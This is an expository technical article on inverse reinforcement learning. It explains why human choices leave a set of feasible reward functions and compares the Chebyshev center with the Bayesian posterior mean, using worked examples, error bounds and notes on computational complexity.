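# Choosing one reward function from the many that fit human choices: the Chebyshev center and the posterior mean

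## Why human choices leave many possible reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person is trying to achieve by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which gives each state and action a number, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the observer sees the behavior and has to infer the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Part of the appeal, as Pieter Abbeel and Ng explained in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), is that an expert can demonstrate a task like driving even though it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off everything that matters.

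Russell noticed in 1998 that behavior does not determine a single reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), repeat the point in its strong form, that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward function. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives an everyday example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). Ben takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. A system that shops for Ben next week has to act on some view of what he likes, and it cannot determine what he likes from this choice alone.

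### States, policies and regret

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and fixed transition probabilities determine which state comes next. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A trajectory ω is one run of states and actions, and its return G(ω; r) is the sum of its rewards under the reward function r. In tasks with no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. J(π; r) is the expected return of policy π under r, and Jmax(r) is the highest expected return any policy achieves.

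Regret, Jmax(r) − J(π; r), is the value a person loses when a system follows π and r is what the person really wants.

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by how often the policy visits that state and action. Expected return is therefore linear in the reward function r, and a statement such as "this policy does at least as well as that one" is a linear inequality in r. If we picture reward functions as points in space, each such inequality rules out the points on one side of a flat boundary.

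To infer a reward function from choices, an observer also needs a behavior model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depend on their reward function. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists the common ones. The simplest assumes that the person always acts optimally. Another allows choices to be worse than optimal, up to a limit. Noisy models assume that people choose better options more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially with an option's value.

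### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function that, under the chosen behavior model, is consistent with the observed choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it out for many kinds of feedback. Let πE be the policy of a demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, the feasible set is

{ r : J(πE; r) = Jmax(r) },

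the reward functions under which the demonstrator has no regret. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by at most t, it is

{ r : J(πE; r) ≥ Jmax(r) − t },

which grows as t grows. And if a person compares two trajectories and judges ω2 to be at least as good as ω1, it is

{ r : G(ω1; r) ≤ G(ω2; r) }.

The comparison makes a single flat cut in the feasible region. An optimal demonstration makes many at once, because πE has to do at least as well as every other policy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test environment with five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest feasible region. Comparisons left the smallest when queries were unlimited, because a teacher can compare any two trajectories, including ones that no sensible demonstrator would produce.

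The true reward function has to satisfy the constraint from every observation, so the candidates are the reward functions in the intersection of the individual sets. A further observation can shrink this candidate set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this to a group of imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared bound on how far they fall short of optimal. They also give a condition under which one more demonstrator is sure to shrink the candidate set. Suppose rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, the earlier demonstrators have visited a set Z of state-action pairs, and the newcomer spends a share α of the time outside Z. The candidate set then strictly shrinks if the newcomer's declared bound is below α/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of pairs in Z. To see why, consider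 the reward function that spreads the reward evenly over Z and puts none elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators are optimal under it because they never leave Z, so their behavior can't rule it out. The newcomer falls short by exactly α/|Z| under it, which exceeds the declared bound, so it is no longer a candidate.

Ng and Russell characterized the feasible set in 2000, but for a long time researchers treated it mainly as something to choose from, and each algorithm had its own rule for choosing. In 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues made computing the whole set the goal. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes this as postponing the selection of a single reward. Computing the whole set also gives the field a well-defined target, so researchers can ask how much data they need to estimate the set to a given accuracy.

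Metelli and colleagues assumed a simulator that could be queried at any state. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption, so that their algorithm has to travel through an unknown environment to learn about it. They also give an explicit recipe for the members of the set when the task has a fixed number of steps. Pick any number V for each state and time step, and any penalty A ≥ 0 for each action that the demonstrator avoids. Then set

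reward = V(this state) − expected V(next state) − A,

with A = 0 for the actions the demonstrator takes. Every choice of V and A yields a reward function that makes the demonstrator optimal, and every feasible reward function arises this way. The recipe shows how much freedom is left over: one number per state and one per avoided action, at every time step.

Lazzati and colleagues then studied the case where the learner has only a fixed dataset. The older definition required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the demonstrator never reaches, which no recording can establish. Their definition requires only that the policy achieve the highest expected return from the start, which is the condition J(πE; r) = Jmax(r) above. When the data leave some transitions unsampled, even this set of reward functions can't be determined, so they bracket it between two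 others: the reward functions that fit in every environment consistent with the data, and those that fit in at least one. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces* (2024), the same three researchers point out two weaknesses of this approach. The number of samples needed grows with the number of states, and membership is all or nothing, so a reward function that very nearly explains the behavior is excluded, just like one that reverses the person's preferences.

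Other papers extend this idea, but none of them narrows the set to a single point. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers demonstrators whose discount factor is unknown. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) replaces reward functions with utility functions over accumulated reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) covers demonstrators who fall short of optimal by an amount within a known range.

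### Why more data does not shrink the set to a point

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what remains unknown about the reward function under each kind of feedback, even with infinite data. Most of this ambiguity comes from rescaling, potential shaping and states that the person never visits.

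The simplest ambiguity is scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An optimal demonstrator would therefore behave identically under both reward functions, and so would a person making error-free comparisons. Errors can reveal the scale if their form and level are known. Suppose people compare trajectories with noise level β, so that the odds of picking the better one are the exponential of β times the gap in return. If a person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, the gap is about 1/β, and if they pick it 95% of the time, the gap is about 3/β. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so it is a fragile way to learn a scale from real people.

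Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, this adds Φ to the reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. These amounts cancel along a trajectory. With discounting they also cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and rescaling together correspond exactly to changing the zero and the unit of the return, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The individual rewards can still look completely different. The free numbers V in Lindner and colleagues' recipe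 represent this same ambiguity.

Choices also reveal little about states a person never enters. If an optimal demonstrator could enter a state but doesn't, an observer learns that going there is not worth it, which puts an upper limit on the state's reward but no lower limit. If the demonstrator could not have reached the state, its reward could be anything. De Font-Reaulx observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. For noisy demonstrators of a standard type, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the known result to continuous states and actions, showing that behavior determines the reward function except for potential shaping and arbitrary changes where the policy never goes.

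A reward function that gives the same number everywhere also fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver that only checks the constraints may return this degenerate solution.

This ambiguity is harmless when every feasible reward function leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the feedback came from. But they also prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, and the transition probabilities differ between training and use, the learned reward can be practically anything at the transitions that changed. Larian and colleagues argue that feedback from several environments helps. Cao and colleagues show that for certain noisy demonstrators, two sufficiently different environments or two discount factors can resolve the ambiguity,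 but such data is often unavailable.

### Why the set needs a bound

Rescaling makes it hard to guard against the worst case. Suppose a policy has a regret of 1 under some feasible r. If 1,000r is also feasible, the policy has a regret of 1,000 under it, and larger multiples give larger regrets. The worst-case regret of every policy is then infinite, unless one policy is optimal for all the candidates. The worst-case distance is also infinite, because no ball of finite size can enclose a ray that extends to infinity. Averaging with equal weight on every member of an unbounded set fails too, because the integral diverges, as Lazzati and Metelli note in their work on centroids.

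A fixed shortfall t limits rescaling somewhat, because t is measured in units of reward. Shaping still leaves the set unbounded, because the potential Φ can be arbitrarily large.

Researchers first normalize or bound the rewards, and they do it in different ways. Some confine each reward to the interval from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues use non-negative rewards that sum to 1. Larian and colleagues describe rewards by a vector of weights and require its length to be at most 1. The bound determines how bad an unvisited state can be, so any worst-case figure depends on the bound the researchers chose. Lazzati and Metelli say it is unclear what bias the box from −1 to 1 introduces compared with some other shape.

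### A triangle of possible rewards

In a small example, let reward be a weighted sum of features, the form that Abbeel and Ng used. Two features have unknown weights w1 and w2, and a reference good has weight 1, which fixes the unit as money would. Having nothing is worth 0. There is one state and one step, an action is the choice of a bundle, and the person never errs. The observer sees three choices.

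| The person takes | over | so |
|---|---|---|
| one unit of feature 1 | nothing | w1 ≥ 0 |
| one unit of feature 2 | nothing | w2 ≥ 0 |
| the reference good | a bundle of one unit of each feature | w1 + w2 ≤ 1 |

Each choice restricts the weights to one side of a line in the plane. Together, the three choices leave a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the feasible set. The first two choices alone would leave an unbounded quarter of the plane. Fixing the reference good's weight at 1 also keeps the set bounded. If that weight were an unknown w0, the third choice would give only w1 + w2 ≤ w0, and the feasible set would be an infinite cone whose slice at w0 = 1 is the triangle.

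Suppose a system must choose for the person between one unit of feature 1 and one unit of feature 2. The weights (0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9) fit all three observations equally well, but the first favors feature 1 and the second favors feature 2. If the system acts on one set of weights and the other is true, its choice gives 0.85 less reward than the other option would have. Asking the person to compare the two options would show which one they prefer, but until someone asks, the system has to choose without that answer.

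### Three ways to pick

One way to choose is to take any member of the set. According to Lazzati and Metelli's work on robustness, most existing methods do this, and in some of them the optimization routine breaks ties. This takes little computation, and the system does very well if the pick is right, but the procedure doesn't limit the loss if the pick is wrong. In the triangle, the pick could be a corner.

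The cautious alternative is to minimize the worst case. Applied to reward functions themselves, this selects the Chebyshev center, the point whose largest distance to any member of the set is smallest. The remaining option is to average the reward functions. Given a prior, which describes how plausible each reward function was before anyone observed a choice, this selects the posterior mean, the average weighted by each function's probability after the choices are observed.

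Neither the Chebyshev center nor the posterior mean is an obvious default, and Lazzati and Metelli defended both in the same year. In the robustness paper, they choose the worst case, arguing that the observer knows only that the true reward function lies in the set that fits the choices and has no distribution over that set. In the centroid paper, they call worst-case methods potentially too conservative and averages a more reasonable compromise, and they construct priors for a situation in which no prior information exists. The two positions differ on what an observer may assume beyond what the choices show. To choose between the two estimates, we need to know which one leaves the person better off, by how much and under which conditions, and whether the answer still holds when the true reward function was never in the set.

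## The Chebyshev center and its error guarantee

Suppose an observer must report one reward function c and knows only that the true one lies in a feasible set F. Let d(c, r) be the distance between the reward functions c and r. The worst error of the estimate c is its distance to the farthest candidate:

e(c) = max d(c, r) over all r in F.

A Chebyshev center is any c that makes e(c) as small as possible. The search runs over all reward functions, so the center need not be a member of F. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2024), in *Chebyshev Centers and Radii for Sets Induced by Quadratic Matrix Inequalities*, define the radius R and the diameter D alongside it:

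R = min e(c) over all c,

D = max d(r, r′) over all r and r′ in F.

The radius is the worst error of the best estimate. The diameter is the largest distance between two candidates.

*A Minimax Chebyshev Estimator for Bounded Error Estimation* (Eldar, Beck and Teboulle, 2008) describes the Chebyshev center geometrically as the center of the smallest ball that encloses F. This holds because e(c) is the radius of the smallest ball around c that contains all of F. *Chebyshev Center of the Intersection of Balls* (Xia, Yang and Wang, 2019) traces the problem of finding the smallest circle that encloses a set of points in the plane to the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester, who posed it in 1857.

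In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the longest side joins (1, 0) and (0, 1), so D = √2 ≈ 1.414. Any circle that contains both of those corners has a radius of at least 0.707. The circle of that radius around their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), also passes through (0, 0), so the center is (0.5, 0.5) and R ≈ 0.707.

The Chebyshev center and its error guarantee depend on which distance is used. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, and the maximum norm is the largest single difference. Lazzati and Metelli consider both in their robustness paper, for tasks with H steps in which the reward may change from step to step. A bound on either distance also bounds the error in a predicted return. A trajectory collects H rewards, so if no single reward is off by more than ε, no return is off by more than Hε. If the Euclidean error is at most ε, no return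 is off by more than √H·ε.

### Errors with a known bound and no known distribution

The idea comes from engineering, where people fit models to noisy measurements. The standard approach assumes a distribution for the noise, usually a Gaussian, and looks for the most likely parameters. In the late 1960s Fred Schweppe assumed only that errors stay within a known limit. Cerone, Lasserre and colleagues (2014), in *A unified framework for solving a general class of conditional and robust*, credit him with founding the field now called set-membership estimation. Each measurement rules out the parameter values that would require an error above the limit, and the remaining values form the "feasible parameter set".

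In *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception*, Tang, Lasserre and Yang (2023) argue that a bound on the noise is easier to establish than its whole distribution. In their computer vision example, a neural network's errors were far from Gaussian.

A set of models is hard to use directly, so an engineer who has to design a controller or run a simulation usually needs to choose one. Cerone and colleagues describe the Chebyshev center, which they call the "central estimate", as one of the most common choices. Mario Milanese and Roberto Tempo developed much of the theory of such estimates in the 1980s.

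Eldar and colleagues compared the Chebyshev center with constrained least squares, which picks the member of the set that best fits the measurements. They object that an estimate can fit the data closely and still be far from the true parameters. In their simulations, an approximate Chebyshev center typically had a much smaller estimation error than constrained least squares. They did not test it against an average over the set, so we can't tell from their results how the center compares with a posterior mean.

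This setup carries over almost directly to reward learning, where choices correspond to measurements and a demonstrator who falls short of the optimum by at most t corresponds to a sensor with bounded error. Lazzati and Metelli made this connection in 2025. In their framework, the observer chooses whatever the application needs, such as a policy or a prediction, to minimize the worst-case loss over the feasible set. If the application needs a reward function, that choice is the Chebyshev center. Choosing a reward function makes sense when nobody knows yet which trajectories the system will have to evaluate, because there are exponentially many and preparing a separate robust answer for each would be inefficient.

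Lazzati and Metelli call the radius the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. If a user can tolerate an error of 0.1 and the radius is 0.3, no estimate can guarantee an error that small, so the user needs more feedback or stronger assumptions. Lazzati and Metelli criticize existing methods for returning a reward function without any such number.

### What the center saves compared with an arbitrary pick

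Suppose first that the observer picks an arbitrary member of F. The truth also lies in F, so the error is at most D. No smaller bound holds for every pick, because if r₁ and r₂ are two members at distance D, the observer may pick r₁ when r₂ is true.

The center can at best halve this error. For any estimate c, the triangle inequality gives

D = d(r₁, r₂) ≤ d(r₁, c) + d(c, r₂) ≤ 2e(c).

This holds for the center too, so D ≤ 2R. In the other direction, R ≤ D, because any member of F already has a worst error of at most D. Together,

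D/2 ≤ R ≤ D.

The proof requires a distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Some losses used to score decisions have neither property, and the bound fails for them.

The same inequality, D ≤ 2R, implies that any reward function in F has a worst error at most twice that of the center. An observer who can't compute the center can therefore use any feasible reward function a solver returns and stay within this bound.

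Under the maximum norm, the center's worst error is always half the diameter D of F. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the smallest and largest values of coordinate i in F. Then D is the largest of the ranges uᵢ − lᵢ. The point with coordinates (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 differs from any point in F by at most half the range in each coordinate, so its worst error is D/2.

Under other norms, D = 2R whenever F is symmetric about a point m, meaning that if r is in F, its mirror image 2m − r is too. These two members are 2d(m, r) apart, which cannot exceed D, so m has a worst error of at most D/2. Shakouri and colleagues prove that for a class of sets that includes ellipsoids, one point is a center under every norm and D = 2R. The centroid of a symmetric set is also m, so the Chebyshev center and the posterior mean under a uniform prior can coincide.

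For Euclidean distance, a theorem that Heinrich Jung published in 1901 covers sets of any shape. In n dimensions,

R ≤ D·√(n / (2(n + 1))).

The factor is 0.5 for n = 1, 0.577 for n = 2 and 0.612 for n = 3, and it approaches 0.707 as n grows. Lazzati and Metelli apply the theorem with n equal to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. The center's worst error is therefore at least 29% and at most 50% smaller than the guarantee for an arbitrary pick.

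The proof is short. Under Euclidean distance, the center c is a weighted average of members of F that lie at exactly the distance R from it. If it were not, a flat boundary would separate c from all of these farthest members, and a small step toward them would shorten all the largest distances at once. Call the farthest members in the average r₁, …, rₘ, with positive weights λ₁, …, λₘ that sum to 1. At most n + 1 of them are necessary. Because the weighted average of the differences rᵢ − c is zero, expanding the squares gives, for each j,

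Σᵢ λᵢ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² = 2R².

Each squared distance on the left is at most D², and the one with i = j is zero, so 2R² ≤ (1 − λⱼ)D². Summing over j gives 2mR² ≤ (m − 1)D². Since m is at most n + 1, Jung's bound follows. The weights λ form the least favorable prior, and the center is its mean.

The bound is tight for a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle in two dimensions and a regular tetrahedron in three. The center of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 is 0.577 from each corner. For the right triangle in the example, this distance is only half the longest side, 0.707 against 1.414, because that side is a diameter of the enclosing circle.

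### Where the center lies

Since the Euclidean center is a weighted average of candidates, it always lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains F. If F is convex, the center is itself a candidate. Eldar and colleagues prove this another way. Take an estimate c outside a convex set F and let p be the nearest point of F. For every r in F,

‖r − c‖² ≥ ‖r − p‖² + ‖p − c‖².

Moving from c to p therefore brings the estimate closer to every candidate at once, so c could not have been the center.

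The feasible sets for optimal demonstrators, for demonstrators with a bounded shortfall and for comparisons are all convex, but normalizing the rewards can make them nonconvex. If a researcher requires the reward vector to have a length of exactly 1, the candidates lie on a sphere, and the center generally lies inside it, so it is not itself a candidate. Cerone and colleagues describe the same problem in engineering, where many feasible sets are not convex and the central estimate may contradict the data or known physical facts.

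Any reward function in the convex hull is a weighted average of candidates, so it satisfies every linear inequality that all of them satisfy. If every candidate gives policy A at least as much return as policy B, the Euclidean center and the posterior mean do too.

Under the maximum norm this protection disappears, even for convex sets. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three rewards. Let F be the convex hull of

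(1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1).

Each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, so the center is (0, 0, 0), with a worst error of 1. But the coordinates of the four points sum to 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the coordinates of every member of F sum to at least 1, and the center is not in F. Suppose one trajectory collects each of the three rewards once and another collects nothing. Every reward function in F gives the first trajectory a total reward at least 1 higher than the second, while the center gives both a total of 0. The center is the all-zero reward function, under which every policy is optimal.

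Lazzati and Metelli write that they know of no earlier work in reward learning that considered estimates outside the feasible set. An observer who wants an estimate inside the set can use what Cerone and colleagues call a conditional Chebyshev center, the point in a prescribed set with the smallest worst-case error. In the example it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any feasible estimate has at least one coordinate of 1/3 or more, and some candidate has −1 in that coordinate, so the worst-case error is at least 4/3. Requiring the estimate to agree with every observed choice therefore raises the worst-case error by a third.

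The maximum norm can also give more than one center. Shakouri and colleagues show that the center is unique under norms whose unit ball has no flat parts, such as the Euclidean norm, but that an equilateral triangle has a line segment of centers under the maximum norm. If the triangle has sides of length 1 and rests on the horizontal axis, its width is 1 and its height is 0.866. The radius is 0.5, which fixes the horizontal coordinate of the center but allows any vertical coordinate from 0.366 to 0.5. The Euclidean center, at a height of 0.289, is not on this segment.

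### Center, incenter and centroid

Three points can be called the middle of a feasible set. The Chebyshev center is the center of the smallest ball that contains the set. The incenter is the center of the largest ball that fits inside the set, so it lies as far as possible from the boundary. The centroid is the average of all points in the set, weighted equally.

The term "Chebyshev center" causes confusion. Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* uses it for the incenter, and Shakouri and colleagues warn in a footnote that definitions differ. They also write, without naming a norm, that finding the center of a polyhedron reduces to a linear program. This is true for the smallest enclosing ball under the maximum norm and for the largest Euclidean ball inside the polyhedron, but not for the smallest Euclidean ball around it.

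In the triangle, with Euclidean distance, the three points are:

| Point | Weights (w1, w2) | Worst error | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev center | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0 |
| Incenter | (0.293, 0.293) | 0.765 | 0.293 |
| Centroid | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.745 | 0.236 |

The incenter and the centroid have their largest error when the true reward function lies at (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the Chebyshev center has its largest error at all three corners.

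All three estimates give the two features equal weight, but the size of that weight differs relative to the reference good, which is worth 1. Suppose a system is offered either the reference good or a bundle of 1.2 units of each feature. Under the Chebyshev center, the bundle is worth 1.2, so the system would take it. The bundle is worth only 0.8 under the centroid and 0.70 under the incenter, so with either of those estimates the system would take the reference good.

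The last column shows that the Chebyshev center lies on the line w1 + w2 = 1, which the worst error doesn't reflect. That line came from the person's third choice. If that choice had shown a slightly stronger preference for the reference good, the line would have moved inward and the center would no longer have been feasible. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) use the incenter for this reason in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, which studies how an observer can infer the costs that an expert is minimizing. An enclosing ball protects against an adversary who picks the true costs from anywhere in the set, but they consider noisy data the more common problem in practice. The observed decisions determine the set's boundary, so a point far from it, such as the incenter, can stay feasible even if those decisions are slightly off.

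Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues measure distance by angle, which ignores the scale of the costs. The Chebyshev center under this distance is the circumcenter, which Omar Besbes and colleagues introduced for inverse optimization. Using this distance also changes the answer in the example. When the weight of the reference good is unknown and the feasible set is a cone, the circumcenter crosses the triangle at (0.414, 0.414) and the incenter by angle at (0.268, 0.268).

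Even with Euclidean distance throughout, the Chebyshev center depends on how a designer describes the options. Let a bundle contain x1 units of feature 1 and x2 units of feature 2. Its reward is

w1·x1 + w2·x2 = w1·(x1 − x2) + (w1 + w2)·x2.

A designer could just as well use x1 − x2 and x2 as the features, with weights w1 and w1 + w2. In these coordinates the triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its Chebyshev center is (0.5, 0.5), which translates back to w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0. The same three choices now lead to an estimate that gives feature 2 no value. The centroid translates back to (0.333, 0.333), the same point as before.

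I consider this a serious weakness of the center when the features have no natural units.

The smallest-volume enclosing ellipsoid avoids this problem because the ellipsoid stretches along with the coordinates. Tang and colleagues compute such ellipsoids and use their centers as estimates. For any triangle, the center of the smallest enclosing ellipse is the centroid, so here a worst-case method that adapts its distance to the set gives the same point as the average.

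### Computing the center

Under Euclidean distance, even the worst error of a given estimate is hard to compute. Distance from a fixed point is a convex function, so the farthest member of a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) is always one of its corners. Knauer, König and Werner (2013) point out in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* that we can measure the distance to each corner if we have a list of them. But we get the sides from the human's choices, and a polytope can have far more corners than sides. For example, 50 rewards that each lie between −1 and 1 form a box with 100 sides and about 10¹⁵ corners.

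Maximizing Euclidean length over a polytope described by its sides is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Xia and colleagues prove hardness for intersections of balls using the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Their idea also applies to a feasible set defined by a single observation. Let n feature weights lie between −1 and 1, and let a person be indifferent between two bundles that differ by aᵢ units of feature i. The feasible set contains the weights in the box with a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ = 0. It is symmetric about zero, so zero is the center. The radius is at most √n, and it equals √n only if some member has every weight equal to 1 or −1. The signs of those weights then split the numbers aᵢ into two groups with equal sums. A fast method for computing the radius, and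 so the error guarantee, would therefore solve the partition problem, even though the center is already known.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove the corresponding result for angles. When the consistent cost vectors form a polyhedral cone, finding the largest angle between a given vector and any vector in the cone amounts to maximizing a quadratic function over a polytope, which is NP-hard. But the incenter has a tractable convex formulation.

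Small problems can still be solved even though the general problem is hard. With m sides in n dimensions, listing the corners takes time on the order of mⁿ, which is manageable for two or three features. Knauer and colleagues show that the exponent has to grow roughly in proportion to n, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Larger problems need a relaxation, an easier problem whose solution bounds the original. *Regularization in Regression with Bounded Noise* (Beck and Eldar, 2007) proposed one for regression, and Eldar and colleagues extended it to more constraints. The squared distance from c to r is ‖r‖² − 2c·r + ‖c‖², and only the term ‖r‖² makes it hard to maximize. The relaxation replaces the products of coordinates with new variables that satisfy looser, convex constraints. The maximum is then taken over a larger set, so the computed radius may be too large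 but never too small. The guarantee therefore remains valid, though it may be weaker than necessary.

In the triangle, both weights lie between 0 and 1, so w1² ≤ w1 and w2² ≤ w2. Replace the squares with u1 and u2, where u1 ≤ w1 and u2 ≤ w2. After exchanging the order of the minimum and the maximum, the best c for given weights is the vector of weights itself, and the remaining problem is to maximize

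u1 + u2 − w1² − w2².

The best choice is u1 = w1 and u2 = w2, which leaves (w1 − w1²) + (w2 − w2²). Each bracket peaks at 0.25 when its weight is 0.5. The relaxed center is therefore (0.5, 0.5), with a bound of √0.5 ≈ 0.707, and both are exact. We need the quadratic form of the constraints here because the linear constraints 0 ≤ w1 ≤ 1 alone would not limit u1. Eldar and colleagues prove that the quadratic form of such an interval never gives a looser bound than the linear form.

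Tang and colleagues use a sequence of increasingly large relaxations whose bounds converge to the true radius. They also remove constraints that the others already imply, which eliminated over 90% of the constraints in a pendulum experiment.

*S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) considers a special case in which one bound limits the unknown's distance from a simple model and another limits the measurement error. Under certain conditions on the measurements, the Chebyshev center is exactly the point that minimizes a weighted sum of the squared distance from the model and the squared misfit to the measurements, with the weight determined by a single equation. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior mean minimizes the same kind of sum, so it equals the Chebyshev center for one ratio of the variances.

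Using the maximum norm makes a Chebyshev center much easier to compute. For each coordinate, one linear program finds the smallest feasible value and another finds the largest, and the midpoints form a center. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps has 200 rewards and needs 400 linear programs. For an optimal demonstrator, Lindner and colleagues' method keeps each program small because it expresses the feasible rewards through state values and penalties instead of comparing the demonstrator with every possible policy. If the midpoints fall outside the feasible set, one more linear program finds the feasible point with the smallest worst-case error.

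## The posterior mean and its dependence on a prior

Unlike the Chebyshev center, which depends only on the most distant members of the feasible set, an average depends on every member, so the observer has to decide how much weight to give each reward function. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning derives these weights from a prior and the observed choices.

### From a prior to a posterior

The standard version dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating a demonstrator's actions as evidence about an unknown reward function. The method combines a prior p(r) with a likelihood, which is the behavior model written as a probability. Let Q*(s, a; r) be the highest expected return available to someone who takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

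exp(α·Q*(s, a; r)) / Σ_b exp(α·Q*(s, b; r)),

where the sum runs over all actions b and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At α = 0 the demonstrator acts at random. At α = 2, an action that is better by 1 has odds of about 7.4 to 1 over its rival. The probabilities of the single choices multiply to give the likelihood of the whole dataset D, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

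p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r)·p(r).

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. An observer who knows only the range of the rewards can use a uniform prior over a box. Gaussian and Laplace priors suit tasks in which most states have rewards near zero, and a prior with peaks at both ends suits tasks with a few valuable goal states. For adventure games, they used the Ising model, a prior from physics, because they expected neighboring states to have related rewards.

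The posterior mean rarely has a formula, so the PolicyWalk algorithm approximates it by sampling. It starts at a random reward function on a grid and repeatedly proposes a move to a neighboring one. It always moves if the neighbor is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the neighbor's posterior density divided by the current one's. The average of the reward functions it visits approaches the posterior mean. Each step requires the optimal policy for the new reward function, but a small change in reward usually changes the policy little or not at all, so the algorithm updates the old policy instead of starting over.

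Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states N if the bound on rewards shrinks like 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because rescaling rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. But if α stays fixed, smaller rewards shrink the differences in value between actions, and the demonstrator's choices become closer to random under the model. So the proof covers demonstrators whose individual choices carry less information as N grows.

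Now let α grow without limit. The likelihood of a choice falls to zero under every reward function that makes another action better, and rises to 1 under every reward function that makes the chosen action the only best one. Exact ties take up no volume if each state and action has its own reward. A uniform prior then leaves a uniform posterior over the feasible set F, whose mean is the centroid:

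m = ∫_F r dr / ∫_F dr.

Error-free comparisons lead to the same result, so in the triangle of possible weights the posterior mean under a uniform prior is (1/3, 1/3).

### Why the mean is best on average

Let m be the posterior mean and c any other estimate. Write r − c as (r − m) + (m − c) and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because r − m averages to zero, which leaves

E‖r − c‖² = E‖r − m‖² + ‖m − c‖².

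The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = m. The posterior mean therefore minimizes expected squared error. An observer who wants to minimize the expected sum of absolute errors should instead report the posterior median of each reward.

The result for decisions is more surprising. Because the expected return J(π; r) of a policy π is linear in r, averaging the returns gives the same number as computing the return of the average reward function:

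E[J(π; r)] = J(π; m).

The expected regret of π is therefore

E[Jmax(r) − J(π; r)] = E[Jmax(r)] − J(π; m).

The policy appears only in the last term, so a policy that is optimal for the mean reward function has the smallest expected regret, as Ramachandran and Amir proved.

Lazzati and Metelli, in the centroid paper, extend the proof to a system that acts in a new environment. That environment may have different transition probabilities, a different discount factor and a different starting state, and the system may have to keep some cost within a budget. These changes affect how often a policy visits each state, which policies are permitted, and Jmax, but the return remains linear in r. An observer can therefore compute m once, discard the rest of the posterior, and still minimize expected regret in every later environment by planning on m. Protecting against the worst 5% of cases requires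 the full posterior, because that criterion is not linear.

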